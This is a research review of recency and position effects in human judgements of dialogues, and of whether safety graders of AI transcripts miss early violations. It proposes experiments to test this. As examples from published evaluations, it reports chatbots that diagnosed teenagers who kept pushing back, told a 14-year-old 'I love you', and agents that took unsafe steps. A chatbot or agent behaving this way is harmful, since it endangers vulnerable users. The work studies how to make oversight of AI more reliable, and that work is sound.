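In *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) compared participants' ratings with those of outside readers. Annotators read 687 spoken conversations between users and a voice assistant, averaging 11.7 turns, and marked each reply as acceptable or not. Like the users, they also rated each conversation from 1 to 5. In a wider analysis of spoken and written conversations, Ghazarian and colleagues found that later replies had more effect on overall ratings,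 but they do not say how much more.

The average of the reply marks matched the annotators' overall ratings reasonably well but did not match the users'. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest this is because annotators could reread the conversation, while users had only heard it and could forget what happened. If so, a safety grader with the full text on screen should, like the annotators, give an overall rating closer to the average across replies.

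However, the annotators who gave the overall ratings had also marked the replies. Their two sets of scores would tend to agree even without rereading, because both reflect the same person's standards. Users may also have cared about things the annotators did not mark, such as whether they got what they wanted. A model that Ghazarian and colleagues trained to predict reply quality supports this. At its best settings, its scores correlated at 0.36 with the users' ratings but only 0.27 with the annotators' ratings of the same conversations, so the users' ratings were not just a noisier version of the annotators'.

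Outside readers can also give more weight to how a conversation ends. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) had five workers rate each of 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The workers treated the recommender as an automated system. They scored three selected replies, then rated the whole conversation on a new page, where they could no longer change their earlier scores. A successful recommendation in the final exchange counted more than earlier exchanges. In 10.8% of the comments explaining their ratings, workers mentioned success at the end, such as a good film "at the very end".

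This is weak evidence of an error, because a conversation about choosing a film succeeds if the person finds one. Siro and colleagues report that workers were satisfied with 64% of the conversations they had called inefficient. The workers' comments suggest that a slow search did not bother them much as long as it produced a film. They were judging roughly by the end result, which is reasonable for this task.

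### One poor reply

In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) seem to have found that a poor reply in the middle of a conversation does considerable harm to how people judge it, which suggests that they don't judge mainly by the last exchange. The researchers asked 109 employees of a large technology company to use an AI system whenever they needed help over about four weeks, which produced 695 conversations. After each conversation, participants rated the empathy of every reply from very poor to very good, then rated the system's empathy overall.

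Conversations with a poor reply scored 0.66 points lower overall on a five-point scale, after adjusting for the AI system and the participant's characteristics. The two groups differed by more than one standard deviation (d = 1.142). If the ratings were normally distributed, the average conversation with a poor reply would score below about 87% of those without one.

Suh and colleagues describe this as the effect of even a single poor reply, but they grouped all conversations with at least one. A reply counted as poor if it was rated "poor" on any one of seven aspects of empathy. Some conversations may have contained several poor replies, so part of the difference could come from conversations that went badly throughout.

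They also did not test whether the position of the poor reply mattered. Their statistical model includes only whether a conversation had one. Conversations with a poor reply averaged 11.7 turns, compared with 9.5 for the others. If poor replies were equally likely at every position, only about one in twelve would come last, so most of the effect would come from earlier ones. But some participants may have stopped because of a poor reply, which could make poor replies more common at the end. One participant asked for a short introduction to an email, twice received five paragraphs, and gave up. The dataset contains both the reply ratings and the overall ratings, so a regression like Smith and colleagues' could include the position of the poor reply.

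The order of the questions may also have made participants less likely to neglect early replies. They reviewed every reply just before giving the overall rating, so an early failure would have been fresh in their minds. Someone who gave a single rating right after the conversation might have overlooked it.

### Poor starts and broken promises

*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) found a more complicated pattern in about 2,100 conversations. Users rated their satisfaction with an AI assistant from 1 to 5 but weren't asked to rate single replies. Instead, Gooding and Grefenstette converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distances between messages. They counted a first reply far from the user's first request as a poor start, and a large average distance between successive messages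 as volatility.

Satisfaction was highest in stable conversations with a poor start and lowest in volatile conversations with a good start. Gooding and Grefenstette conclude that users reward a system for recovering from an early error and resent one that starts well and then disappoints.

A recency effect alone cannot explain the first half of this result. If no reply has a negative weight, a good start followed by a stable conversation must score at least as well as a poor start followed by the same conversation. For the poor start to score higher, users must either give the opening a negative weight or compare later replies with the expectations it created.

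The pattern may not reflect quality at all. A reply can be far from the request in meaning because it is irrelevant or because it adds something new. Across all the conversations, satisfaction was slightly higher in those with more volatility near the end, and in those whose final reply was further from the user's stated goal. Those results would be strange if distance were a good measure of poor quality. The volatility measure also covered the whole conversation, including the start. Gooding and Grefenstette screened many pairs of measures and examined the four with the widest range of predicted satisfaction. This selects for extreme results, which may rest on few conversations.

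Gooding and Grefenstette found that satisfaction was related to the first reply's distance from the request, but also to measures of the ending and of the whole conversation. They did not compare the influence of early and late replies, and conversations with the best-rated pattern started poorly. *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites the study for the claim that early exchanges disproportionately shape perceived quality, but even taken at face value, the study does not show that people give early replies the most weight.

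The scoring formula that Gong and colleagues use doesn't favour early exchanges either. It gives the first two a weight of 0.10 each and divides the remaining 0.80 equally among the others. In a ten-exchange conversation, every exchange gets 0.10. If the conversation ends after five, the first two still get 0.10 each, while the last three get about 0.27 each.

Gong and colleagues also report a "warm-up effect" in 16 of 17 AI systems, meaning that an AI judge gave the first two replies lower empathy scores than later ones. The scores do not measure how much the early replies influenced anyone's opinion of the whole conversation, and no people gave overall ratings in the study.

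### Scores with recency built in

*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) assumed a recency effect when assigning overall satisfaction scores to 112 conversations about programming whose users had not given any. Testing those scores for a recency effect would find one because the scoring method built it in.

*SKG-Eval* (2026), an automatic scoring method, gives each exchange about 10.5% more weight than the one before. In a conversation of ten exchanges, the first gets a weight of 0.06 and the last 0.15. The method then adds 2.5 times the slope of a line fitted to the ten scores, which raises the overall score if the conversation improves and lowers it if the conversation gets worse. The paper argues that a plain average is unfair to conversations that improve and too lenient on ones that get worse.

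The trend term shifts weight from the first exchange to the last, because a better last reply raises the slope and a better first reply lowers it. When the two parts of the formula are combined, the last exchange has a weight of about 0.33 and the first has about −0.04, so a better first reply slightly lowers the final score unless the score has already reached its limit of 0 or 1. A negative weight like this could make a poor start an advantage, as in Gooding and Grefenstette's results. It would make no sense in safety grading, where an early violation should never improve a transcript's chances of passing.

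### Search sessions and phone calls

Researchers who study search engines have a similar problem, because one person may enter several queries before finding what they need. Jiang and Allan (2016), in *Correlation Between System and User Metrics in a Session*, analysed 80 search sessions by 20 people, averaging 4.9 queries per session. They scored the results of each query by relevance, then compared the scores with how well the searchers thought they had done and how difficult they found the task.

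| Query results | Correlation with self-rated performance | Correlation with rated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| First query | 0.26 | −0.18 |
| Best query | 0.27 | −0.19 |
| Worst query | 0.35 | −0.36 |
| Last query | 0.37 | −0.44 |
| Average of all queries | 0.35 | −0.33 |

The last query had the strongest correlation in both columns, but only by a small margin over the worst query and the average. For self-rated performance, even the difference between the first and last queries was only about 0.11. With 80 sessions, the standard error of a single correlation is about 0.1, and four sessions from the same person provide less information than four from different people.

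The larger difference for difficulty may arise because a hard task can make the last query go badly, rather than because a poor last query makes the task seem harder. Jiang and Allan suggest that failing to find effective queries late in a session may be a sign of a difficult task.

Later work described in *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024) found that measures with more weight on recent queries correlated best with searchers' satisfaction. According to the same source, however, someone satisfied by the first few queries may not enter any more. Whether a query is the last one therefore depends partly on how well it worked. The same is true of the last reply in chatbot conversations that users can end when they like. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the length at six replies each.

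Studies of phone calls provide stronger evidence, because researchers can choose when to degrade the sound. In *Instantaneous and Overall Judgements for Time-Varying Speech Quality*, listeners judged the sound continuously and then rated it overall. The overall ratings depended on when the quality dropped or improved, and they showed a recency effect. Listeners also took about 10 seconds to react to a large drop but about 30 seconds for a large improvement. A call that improves only in its last few seconds may therefore end before the listener's opinion reflects the change.

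Engineers include the effect in their calculations. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, describes two ways to estimate the quality of a whole call from scores for short samples. One averages the scores, and the other also allows for recency.

The recency effect may be weaker over longer periods. When Guse, Hohlfeld and colleagues (2020) had 93 people use an audio service over six days, the effect was not statistically significant. Poor sound also differs from an unsafe reply, because a late message in a transcript can change what an early one meant, whereas listeners have no reason to reinterpret a crackle they heard a minute ago.

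### From satisfaction to a safety verdict

A regression coefficient can be read as a position weight only under demanding conditions:

- The scores must be equally accurate at every position.
- Each score must reflect its own exchange and nothing that came before it.
- No unmeasured feature that affects the overall rating may be linked to late exchanges in particular.
- The length of the conversation must not depend on how well it is going.

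Smith and colleagues' regression meets the last condition but probably fails the others. Placing the same exchange at different positions, as in the phone-call experiment, avoids most of these problems.

In Jiang and Allan's data, the quality of the last query accounts for only about 14% of the variation in self-rated performance. This is a correlation, and some of the remaining variation is noise, but it would be hard to reconcile the figure with the idea that people ignore everything before the end.

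These studies also gave users no rule for choosing an overall rating, so a user who forgives a bad start because the conversation ended well has not made a mistake. The size of a recency effect in satisfaction ratings is therefore a poor guide to how often graders with a rule would reach the wrong verdict.

Users and graders can disagree about whether a reply is good. One participant in Suh and colleagues' study told the system they felt guilty and heartbroken about suing their own sister. The system said it could not help and recommended talking to a mental health professional or someone they trusted. The participant complained that the system had refused a cry for help. A safety grader might well pass that reply, and might prefer it to a warmer one with bad advice. If the reply came last in the conversation, it would lower the user's rating but improve the grader's opinion.

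The nearest comparison from safety scoring is an AI judge used by Weilnhammer and colleagues. It scored each exchange without seeing the rest of the conversation, and it also scored each conversation as a whole. The average of the exchange scores closely tracked the whole-conversation scores. This suggests that averaging may describe some safety judgements well, but people may not score conversations the way the model does. As with remembered pain, the ending could also carry some extra weight even when overall scores closely match the average.

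Serious violations are also much rarer than dull or unhelpful replies, which makes position weights harder to estimate from ordinary transcripts. In a satisfaction study, almost every reply can be slightly better or worse than another, so every conversation provides some information about every position. By contrast, nine of the ten exchanges in the warfarin transcript are harmless. If a violation occurred at each position in 5% of transcripts, a sample the size of Smith and colleagues' would contain only about 14 transcripts with a violation in the last exchange, and some of those would also have violations elsewhere.

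## What published safety evaluations show about their graders

Safety graders usually have a written standard for what counts as a failure, unlike the users who rated chatbots for enjoyment or usefulness. Four evaluations published in 2026 describe their human graders in enough detail to compare. All four report how closely the graders agreed, but none reports whether graders were more likely to notice a failure near the end of a transcript than near the start.

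### Clinicians reading conversations about suicide risk

VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. One AI model plays the user, and another scores the conversation. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked those scores against the judgement of six clinicians employed by the mental-health company Spring Health. The clinicians graded 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three of the six read each conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot was in it.

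The clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions: whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, held a supportive conversation and respected the limits of AI. They rated each dimension as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm or not relevant, for a total of 1,350 ratings. The most serious problem within a dimension determines its rating, much like an any-violation rule.

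Bentley and colleagues limited the conversations to 20 turns or 4,000 words. They also ended every conversation with a chatbot reply, so that the chatbot could respond if the user revealed a risk late. If a user first mentions a suicide plan in their last message, only the chatbot's final reply can address it, so a clinician who lets that reply decide several ratings is applying the rubric correctly.

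Most of the serious failures in these conversations were omissions, which have no single position in a transcript. GPT-4o gave 98 ratings of high potential for harm. Judging by the reasons that Bentley and colleagues list, 95 of these were for something the chatbot failed to do, such as asking whether the user had suicidal thoughts or giving a crisis line. The other three were for something it did, such as sharing information about suicide methods. These are the AI judge's ratings, but the clinicians chose the same category about as often (23.9% of their ratings, against 21.8% of GPT-4o's).

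Forgetting early exchanges would make graders too harsh on omissions and too lenient on harmful acts. The rubric gives the best rating for asking about risk if the chatbot asks at least one clear, direct question when needed, so a grader who forgot that it asked in exchange 2 would wrongly fail it. If the chatbot instead gave dangerous advice in exchange 2, a grader who forgot the advice would wrongly pass it. Because these errors could cancel out, a study that combined omissions with harmful acts could find no average effect of position even if graders often forgot early exchanges.

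Bentley and colleagues measured inter-rater agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The clinicians' alpha was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82). All three gave the same rating in 336 of the 450 combinations of conversation and dimension. Bentley and colleagues warn that agreement may be higher than among clinicians from different organisations, because these six shared an employer and its procedures.

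When two clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was best practice from one and high potential for harm from the other, which accounted for 27.5% of the 229 pairs of conflicting ratings. A different answer to a single item on the form can separate two clinicians this far. In some cases, one clinician may have overlooked a reply that the other noticed, but the published results don't show where such replies were. Bentley and colleagues do not report asking the clinicians to cite turns, and they do not break down the ratings by where the problem occurred.

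Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe a later version of the test with conversations of up to 30 turns. The judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. In each dimension, it checks for the most severe problems first and moves on to the next dimension as soon as it finds any problem. Belli and colleagues found that this kind of structure made clinicians more consistent with one another. It may also leave less room for a general impression formed at the end, since each question covers one specific behaviour.

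However, Belli and colleagues told the AI models playing the users to stop if they seemed unlikely to get more good information, and many stopped in apparent frustration. The last reply in those conversations is therefore more likely to be poor. As with Weilnhammer and colleagues' stopping rule, graders could react strongly to these endings without giving them too much weight.

### Clinicians who cited the relevant turns

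*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers, each up to 20 exchanges long. An AI judge scored every conversation against 22 safety criteria. To help choose and calibrate the judge, ten clinicians graded 30 of the conversations, three clinicians per conversation. Before seeing the judge's result, each clinician decided which criteria applied, marked whether the chatbot met, partly met or missed each one, and cited the relevant turns.

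Unlike a verdict alone, these citations show which parts of the conversation a clinician relied on. For example, one clinician might fail a chatbot for a diagnosis in exchange 7, while another passes it and cites only exchange 15. But Mock and colleagues measure agreement on the scores, not on the cited turns, and they do not report whether clinicians missed early failures more often than late ones.

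The judge's instructions for late behaviour vary by criterion. If a criterion applies more than once, the judge must return the worst score, so a chatbot cannot make up for a forbidden act by behaving well afterwards. For some required actions, the chatbot doesn't have to meet the teenager's need in an early reply, but it fails if it never meets the need or if a later reply undoes what it did. When the danger is urgent, the chatbot must use its next reply to direct the teenager to help to earn a full pass.

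Mock and colleagues do not say whether the clinicians received the same instructions as the judge. If the clinicians didn't, one could have accepted a late correction that the judge had to disregard, and the two would have disagreed about the rule rather than about what happened.

In one published conversation, a 14-year-old repeatedly asks a chatbot to say "I love you". The chatbot resists at first, then says it as part of a role-play in exchange 6 and without qualification in exchanges 10, 11 and 13. In exchange 15, the last, it apologises for having blurred the boundary. The AI judge failed the conversation on the criterion that forbids a romantic relationship with the user. A grader who gave most weight to the ending might have passed it, but there are no clinicians' verdicts on this conversation for comparison.

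The three clinicians' alpha was 0.55, well below the figure for VERA-MH. Mock and colleagues attribute this to real differences in clinical judgement about when a criterion applies. Their chosen AI judge matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of the 612 cases that had a majority, but its alpha was only 0.63 because the criterion did not apply in most cases. The judge and the majority both scored the chatbot's response in only 58 cases. Dividing those into early, middle and late groups would leave about 19 in each, and some of them would be passes.

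Certain failures also tend to occur late in the conversations. Chatbots without special safety instructions diagnosed a mental health condition more often when teenagers kept pushing back after the chatbot set a limit, with failures rising by 11.8 percentage points. In one example, the chatbot told a persistent teenager that they had depression by the seventh message, but gave no diagnosis when the teenager accepted its first refusal. Graders might judge a diagnosis more or less harshly after seeing the chatbot refuse several times. A simple comparison of early and late failures could not separate that reaction from a recency effect.

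### Agents judged over a whole run or at one decision

Chen and colleagues used much longer transcripts for LPS-Bench, with a nominal limit of 100 steps per run. Two project members with experience in agent safety labelled each of the 216 runs safe, unsafe or failed for technical reasons. The instructions include a rule for one kind of misleading ending. If an agent takes an unsafe step and a technical fault later stops the run, the label is still unsafe.

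Each run also came with its own criterion. In one case, a user asks an agent to book a row of theatre seats for "the product leads", and the agent must find out who they are before it books. An annotator who knows this can find the booking and check what the agent asked beforehand. The ending then has less room to influence the label than if the annotator had to judge whether the agent seemed safe overall.

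The annotators gave the same label to 210 of the 216 runs, or 97%. Chen and colleagues do not correct this for chance agreement, but the correction would probably be small. Their results for the three agents in the sample suggest that about a third of the runs were safe. Technical failures aside, two people labeling at random in those proportions would agree 56% of the time, which would make the corrected figure about 0.94.

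Some of the agreement may come from easy cases. One of the three agents behaved safely in only about 6% of its runs in the main results, so two annotators would agree on most of its runs if they both expected it to fail. Chen and colleagues divide their results by type of risk, kind of task and AI model, but not by the step at which the violation occurred, and their instructions do not ask annotators to cite that step. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the annotators followed these long runs equally well from beginning to end.

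*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) cuts an existing agent record either where the risk first becomes apparent or just before the harmful action, then has the AI system under test write the next thought and action. Graders judge only that continuation, not the whole run. Because the continuation comes last in every transcript, graders are right to put all the weight on the last item.

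In this format, graders are more likely to go wrong by neglecting what came before. In one example, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running a video-editing program in the original record and an intensive-care monitor in an edited version. Scheduling the shutdown is far more dangerous in the edited version, but the action is the same, so a grader who read only the final action could not tell the two versions apart.

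In Shang and colleagues' human check, three annotators labelled each of 243 samples. Alpha was 0.76 on the 84 samples about whether the action was safe, but only 0.51 on the 82 samples about how well the agent's written reasoning recognised the risk. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed cut measures one decision and does not capture how problems compound over a full run. An agent that takes many slightly risky steps could look acceptable at each cut.

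| Evaluation | Length of transcripts | What people scored | Verdict rule | Did graders cite turns? | Results by position of violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | up to 20 turns or 4,000 words | whole conversation, on five dimensions | worst problem sets each dimension's rating | not reported | no |
| Mock and colleagues | up to 20 exchanges | each criterion that applied | worst score counts for the AI judge; clinicians' rule not reported | yes | no |
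| Chen and colleagues | up to 100 steps | whole run | any unsafe step fails the run | not in the instructions | no |
| Shang and colleagues | varies, cut at a decision | next thought and action only | action must avoid the specified risk | not needed for a single action | no, the scored action is always last |

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared bias

High agreement shows that graders are consistent, but they could all be making the same mistake. Suppose two people grade 100 transcripts under a rule that fails any transcript containing a violation. Twenty transcripts contain an early violation, 20 contain a late one and 60 are clean. If both graders notice only late violations, they fail the same 20 transcripts and pass the same 80, so they agree perfectly but miss half of the unsafe transcripts.

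Correcting for chance doesn't help. Krippendorff's alpha is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

These two graders never disagree, so alpha is 1. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the disagreement expected by chance is approximately 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of all verdicts that are fails. The table applies this formula to other pairs of graders reading the same 100 transcripts. Where graders miss only some violations, the calculation assumes their misses are independent of each other.

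| What the two graders notice | Unsafe transcripts each one misses, out of 40 | Transcripts on which they disagree | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both notice only late violations | 20 and 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Both notice every late violation and half of the early ones | 10 and 10 | 10 | 0.76 |
| Both notice three quarters of violations, wherever they fall | 10 and 10 | 15 | 0.64 |
| One notices everything, the other only late violations | 0 and 20 | 20 | 0.52 |

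The second and third pairs make the same number of mistakes, but the pair with the position bias agrees more often. Its mistakes all fall on the same 20 transcripts, so the two graders are more likely to make the same ones. Replacing one grader in the first pair with someone who notices everything lowers alpha from 1.00 to 0.52, even though the grading has improved.

The VERA-MH clinicians' alpha of 0.77 is therefore compatible with either a considerable recency effect or none. The lower figure for SAFE-Teen does not mean that its clinicians neglected early exchanges more. Both studies used more than two categories, so the comparison with this table is only approximate.

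Majority votes have the same weakness. Bentley and colleagues compared the AI judge mainly with the rating that at least two of the three clinicians gave. If each clinician independently has a 60% chance of missing an early violation, a majority of three will miss it about 65% of the time, slightly more often than a single clinician would.

Leaving out runs on which graders disagree can also hide recency effects. Chen and colleagues compared their AI judge with human labels only on the 210 runs where both annotators agreed. This provides a clear reference label, but it would exclude any run in which one annotator noticed an early violation and the other missed it. There were only six disagreements, so the effect on their results must be small, but it could be much larger in an evaluation whose graders often disagree.

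*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) makes a similar argument about tests in which AI models play the users. If the simulated users behave unrealistically, graders may agree perfectly about conversations that misrepresent how the system treats real people. A recency effect would distort how graders read the transcript rather than the transcript itself.

Many evaluations report even less. Caban examined 55 papers on AI agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers to illustrate known problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for decisions about deployment or legal compliance. These thresholds can exclude erratic graders, but the two graders who noticed only late violations would pass both.

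### How large other differences between graders can be

The best recent measurement of how much individual graders differ comes from a study of an AI system that interviews job applicants by video (Zhang and Esposito, 2026, *Reliability of AI Agents*). Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings on qualities such as latency, sound and conversation structure. In nine batches that two reviewers both worked on, one reviewer's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than the other's.

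The difference between the reviewers was large compared with any change in the system's performance. A recording's batch explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and the figure rose to 16.2% when Zhang and Esposito also accounted for the reviewer. The stricter reviewer joined partway through the period, which made the system's average scores look flat. After adjusting for the reviewers, they found that scores had risen by 0.53 standard deviations.

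The two reviewers generally scored different recordings within a batch. Differences between the recordings could explain some of the gap but are unlikely to explain most of it, because the same reviewer was stricter in all nine batches, by 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations.

The reviewer who gave lower overall scores flagged critical failures in 2.0% of recordings, while the other flagged them in 5.0%, so neither was consistently harsher. They disagreed much more about matters of degree than about clear events. The gap between them was 1.40 standard deviations for latency, where a reviewer has to decide how long a pause is too long, but close to zero for whether the video froze. Safety graders may also differ more about whether a reply was supportive enough than about whether it named a suicide method.

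Zhang and Esposito's result shows that differences between graders can be as large as a substantial order effect, although they did not study position and so provide no direct evidence about recency. In Koch and colleagues' step-by-step experiment, reversing the order of the evidence changed the auditors' estimates by about 0.6 standard deviations. If one grader read all the transcripts with early violations and a stricter grader read all those with late ones, the difference in strictness could look like a recency effect. The opposite assignment could hide a real one.

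### The missing direct evidence

No published study appears to have compared safety graders' verdicts on the same transcript with different final exchanges, or on transcripts where the same violation appears early for some graders and late for others. Earlier experiments with auditors, jurors and doctors make a recency effect in safety grading plausible, but the participants did not grade AI transcripts.

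Researchers already produce closely matched transcripts, but they use them to study AI systems. Mock and colleagues copy a conversation at a chosen point and continue each copy differently to see how a chatbot responds when a teenager accepts or refuses help. The copies begin identically, as a test of graders would require, but everything after the split can differ, including how badly the chatbot behaves, so graders should give some copies different verdicts. An AI judge also did nearly all the scoring.

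The existing human grades could still provide indirect evidence. Bentley and colleagues have published their conversations and the clinicians' ratings, so other researchers could locate the harmful replies and check whether clinicians missed the early ones more often. This is harder for SAFE-Teen, since Mock and colleagues withhold most of the conversations because of their content. Either analysis would need a separate, careful search for violations, because relying on the clinicians' verdicts would leave out every violation that all three had missed.

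## How to test safety graders directly

Researchers could measure recency effects in safety grading by giving graders transcripts that differ only in where a violation falls or how the conversation ends. Three designs would test different claims.

| Design | What differs between groups of graders | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Move the violation | The same violation comes early, in the middle or last | A violation has extra weight when it comes last |
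| Swap the ending | The last exchange is benign or troubling, and everything before it is identical | The ending dominates the verdict |
| Hide the ending | Some graders stop before the last exchange | Seeing the ending changes the verdict at all |

No grader should read two versions of the same conversation, because the second version would give away what the researchers had changed.

### Moving the violation

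Each transcript in this design contains nine harmless exchanges and one unsafe one, which comes second, fifth or tenth. If the rule is that any violation fails the transcript, the fail rate should be the same for all three positions. If graders fail more transcripts when the violation comes last than when it comes in the middle, they are giving the last position extra weight. The design needs the middle position because graders who skim the middle might catch early and late violations equally often, and comparing only those two positions would then show no difference.

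*LALM-as-a-Judge* tested AI judges with a similar design. It replaced one turn at a time in 100 safe spoken conversations with an unsafe one, which produced 24,000 versions. It compared how far each judge's safety score (from 0 to 1) dropped when the unsafe turn came first and when it came last. The average gap between the two drops was 0.31 for one judge and 0.03 for another. These averages ignore the direction of the gap, so they do not show whether the first or the last turn counted for more. A study of human graders should report the direction.

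Five people also rated 100 of the unsafe conversations. On average they caught 97%, and they caught every violation in the three highest of five severity levels. The published results break these ratings down by severity but not by position. With so few misses, even a real position effect would have been hard to see. An experiment on graders therefore needs violations that people sometimes overlook or excuse, and a small pilot could identify them.

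Graders should read some clean transcripts too. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) compared AI judges' verdicts on 416 faulty records of medical agents with their verdicts on the correct originals. Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct records, so their flags on faulty records were weak evidence that they had noticed the fault. Human graders who fail most clean transcripts would likewise be poor subjects for testing whether a fault's position in the transcript affects the grade.

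Violations should appear equally often in each position across the whole experiment. *Strategic and Dynamic Temporal Weighting for Perceptual Decisions in Humans and Macaques* found that people can change how much weight they give to different parts of a sequence. If most violations came last, graders might learn to focus on the end, and the experiment would create the recency effect it was meant to measure. A sample of real failures could have the opposite problem, since the decisive errors tended to come early in a set of 184 real agent records described in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026).

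### Swapping the ending

Testing whether the last exchange alone decides the verdict takes four versions of each conversation. The troubling ending here is an unsafe reply.

| Earlier exchanges | Ending | Verdict under an any-violation rule | Verdict if the ending dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Benign | pass | pass |
| Clean | Troubling | fail | fail |
| Several violations | Benign | fail | pass |
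| Several violations | Troubling | fail | fail |

Only the third row separates the two explanations. If the ending dominates, most graders should pass those transcripts. If a benign ending raises the pass rate only from 5% to 15%, it has some influence but does not dominate. Researchers could also test a curt or evasive ending that contains no violation. This ending should not change any verdict under an any-violation rule, so any effect would be an error.

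Medical educators have already run a version of this experiment. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervising doctors to grade trainees' decisions in six written cases. In every case, the trainee failed to consider a second possible diagnosis. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last paragraph, where the patient either recovered or came to harm because the trainee had missed the correct diagnosis. On a scale from 1 to 10 with a pass mark of 6, the average score was 6.26 with the good ending and 5.25 with the bad one. The supervisors then wrote feedback and graded the trainees again, but the scores did not change significantly.

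Psychologists call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. It resembles recency but has a different cause. The last paragraph told supervisors what happened to the patient, which might have influenced them just as much at the top of the page. In a test of recency, the ending should therefore show what the AI system did without reporting whether the user came to harm. Another group could read about the harm first, to measure outcome bias separately.

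### Hiding the ending

If graders fail more transcripts with a troubling ending than with a benign one, the troubling ending could be making them harsher, or the benign one could be making them more lenient. A group that never sees the ending provides a baseline. Plaum, Visser and colleagues included such a group in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit* (2024), when they asked 191 Dutch doctors to judge the care in four emergency cases. The table gives the share of doctors who considered the care adequate in three of those cases.

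| Case | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | 24% | 8% | 5% |

The bad outcome accounted for nearly all of the difference in the abdominal pain case. In the chest pain case, few doctors approved of the care even without knowing the outcome, so a bad outcome could hardly lower the approval rate, and most of the difference came from the good outcome. In the fourth case, a headache that the doctor had handled very well, the outcome made no significant difference. Safety researchers should likewise expect a transcript's ending to matter less when the earlier conduct is clearly good or clearly bad.

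A drawback of stopping graders early is that exchange 9 becomes the last one they read, so anyone who gives extra weight to whatever comes last will give it to exchange 9. This design therefore measures the effect of seeing a particular ending, not the weight of the last position in general. Stopping early also shortens the transcript, so another group should read a version with a harmless exchange removed from the middle. All graders should know that they may be reading only part of a conversation.

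Asking the same graders for a verdict after exchange 9 and another after exchange 10 would require fewer graders, but the first verdict could change how they weigh what follows, as the title of *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* suggests. Qiao and Lagnado found a recency effect only among people who judged the evidence step by step.

### Estimating position weights

Moving a violation between three positions gives only three fail rates. To estimate a weight for every position, researchers need transcripts in which severity varies throughout. They can then fit a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a fail verdict:

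log[P / (1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + b₁₀s₁₀ + g + t

- P is the probability that a particular grader fails a particular transcript.
- s₁ to s₁₀ are the severities of the exchanges, from 0 to 1.
- b₁ to b₁₀ show how much each severity raises the log odds of a fail. Dividing one of them by the sum of all ten gives the position weight.
- g is the grader's strictness.
- t covers anything else that makes a conversation easier or harder to pass. All versions of a conversation share the same t, because a separate term for each version would absorb the effect of moving the violation.

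The severity scores must come from people who do not give verdicts. In the regression on chatbot ratings by Smith and colleagues, the same workers gave both, so one opinion could affect the other. The scorers should read the conversation only up to the exchange they are scoring. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used a similar principle to label agents' errors, counting a step as an error only if it was wrong given the evidence available at the time.

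Even careful scorers will disagree. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, when at least two annotators agreed that a conversation contained risk, they agreed on the turn where it began in only 61.3% of cases. As with the chatbot ratings, less accurate scores for early exchanges would look like a recency effect. Researchers should average several scores for each exchange and check that scorers agree equally well at every position.

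If, for example, graders fail 12% of clean transcripts, 65% of those with a violation anywhere in the first nine exchanges, and 80% of those with a violation in the tenth, the coefficients are about 2.6 for each of the first nine positions and 3.4 for the last. The last exchange then has a position weight of 3.4 divided by 26.9, or about 0.13, compared with 0.10 if all the weights were equal. A 15-point difference in fail rates would be a serious problem for an evaluation, but a weight of 0.13 is far short of dominance, which requires a weight above one half.

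This calculation assumes that the effects of several violations add up. Transcripts with a single violation cannot test that assumption, so they cannot rule out dominance on their own. The ending-swap design tests the assumption directly by putting several violations before a safe ending.

The regression and the simpler method of moving a single item led to identical conclusions in *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism*, a laboratory study of how people compare two changing brightness levels. But estimating a reliable curve for one individual takes many decisions. *An Accumulation-of-Evidence Task Using Visual Pulses for Mice Navigating in Virtual Reality* plots separate curves only for mice that completed at least 1,000 trials. Few graders will read 1,000 transcripts, so a safety study would have to pool its graders and estimate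 an average curve.

### Reading the curve

*A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference* summarises the curve of weights with one number, the slope β of an exponential function, which is positive when the weights rise towards the end (recency) and negative when they fall (primacy). With β at 0.1, the last of ten exchanges would have about 2.5 times the weight of the first. When the researchers changed the task, the slope moved towards recency in all 12 observers, so a result from one kind of grading may not apply to another.

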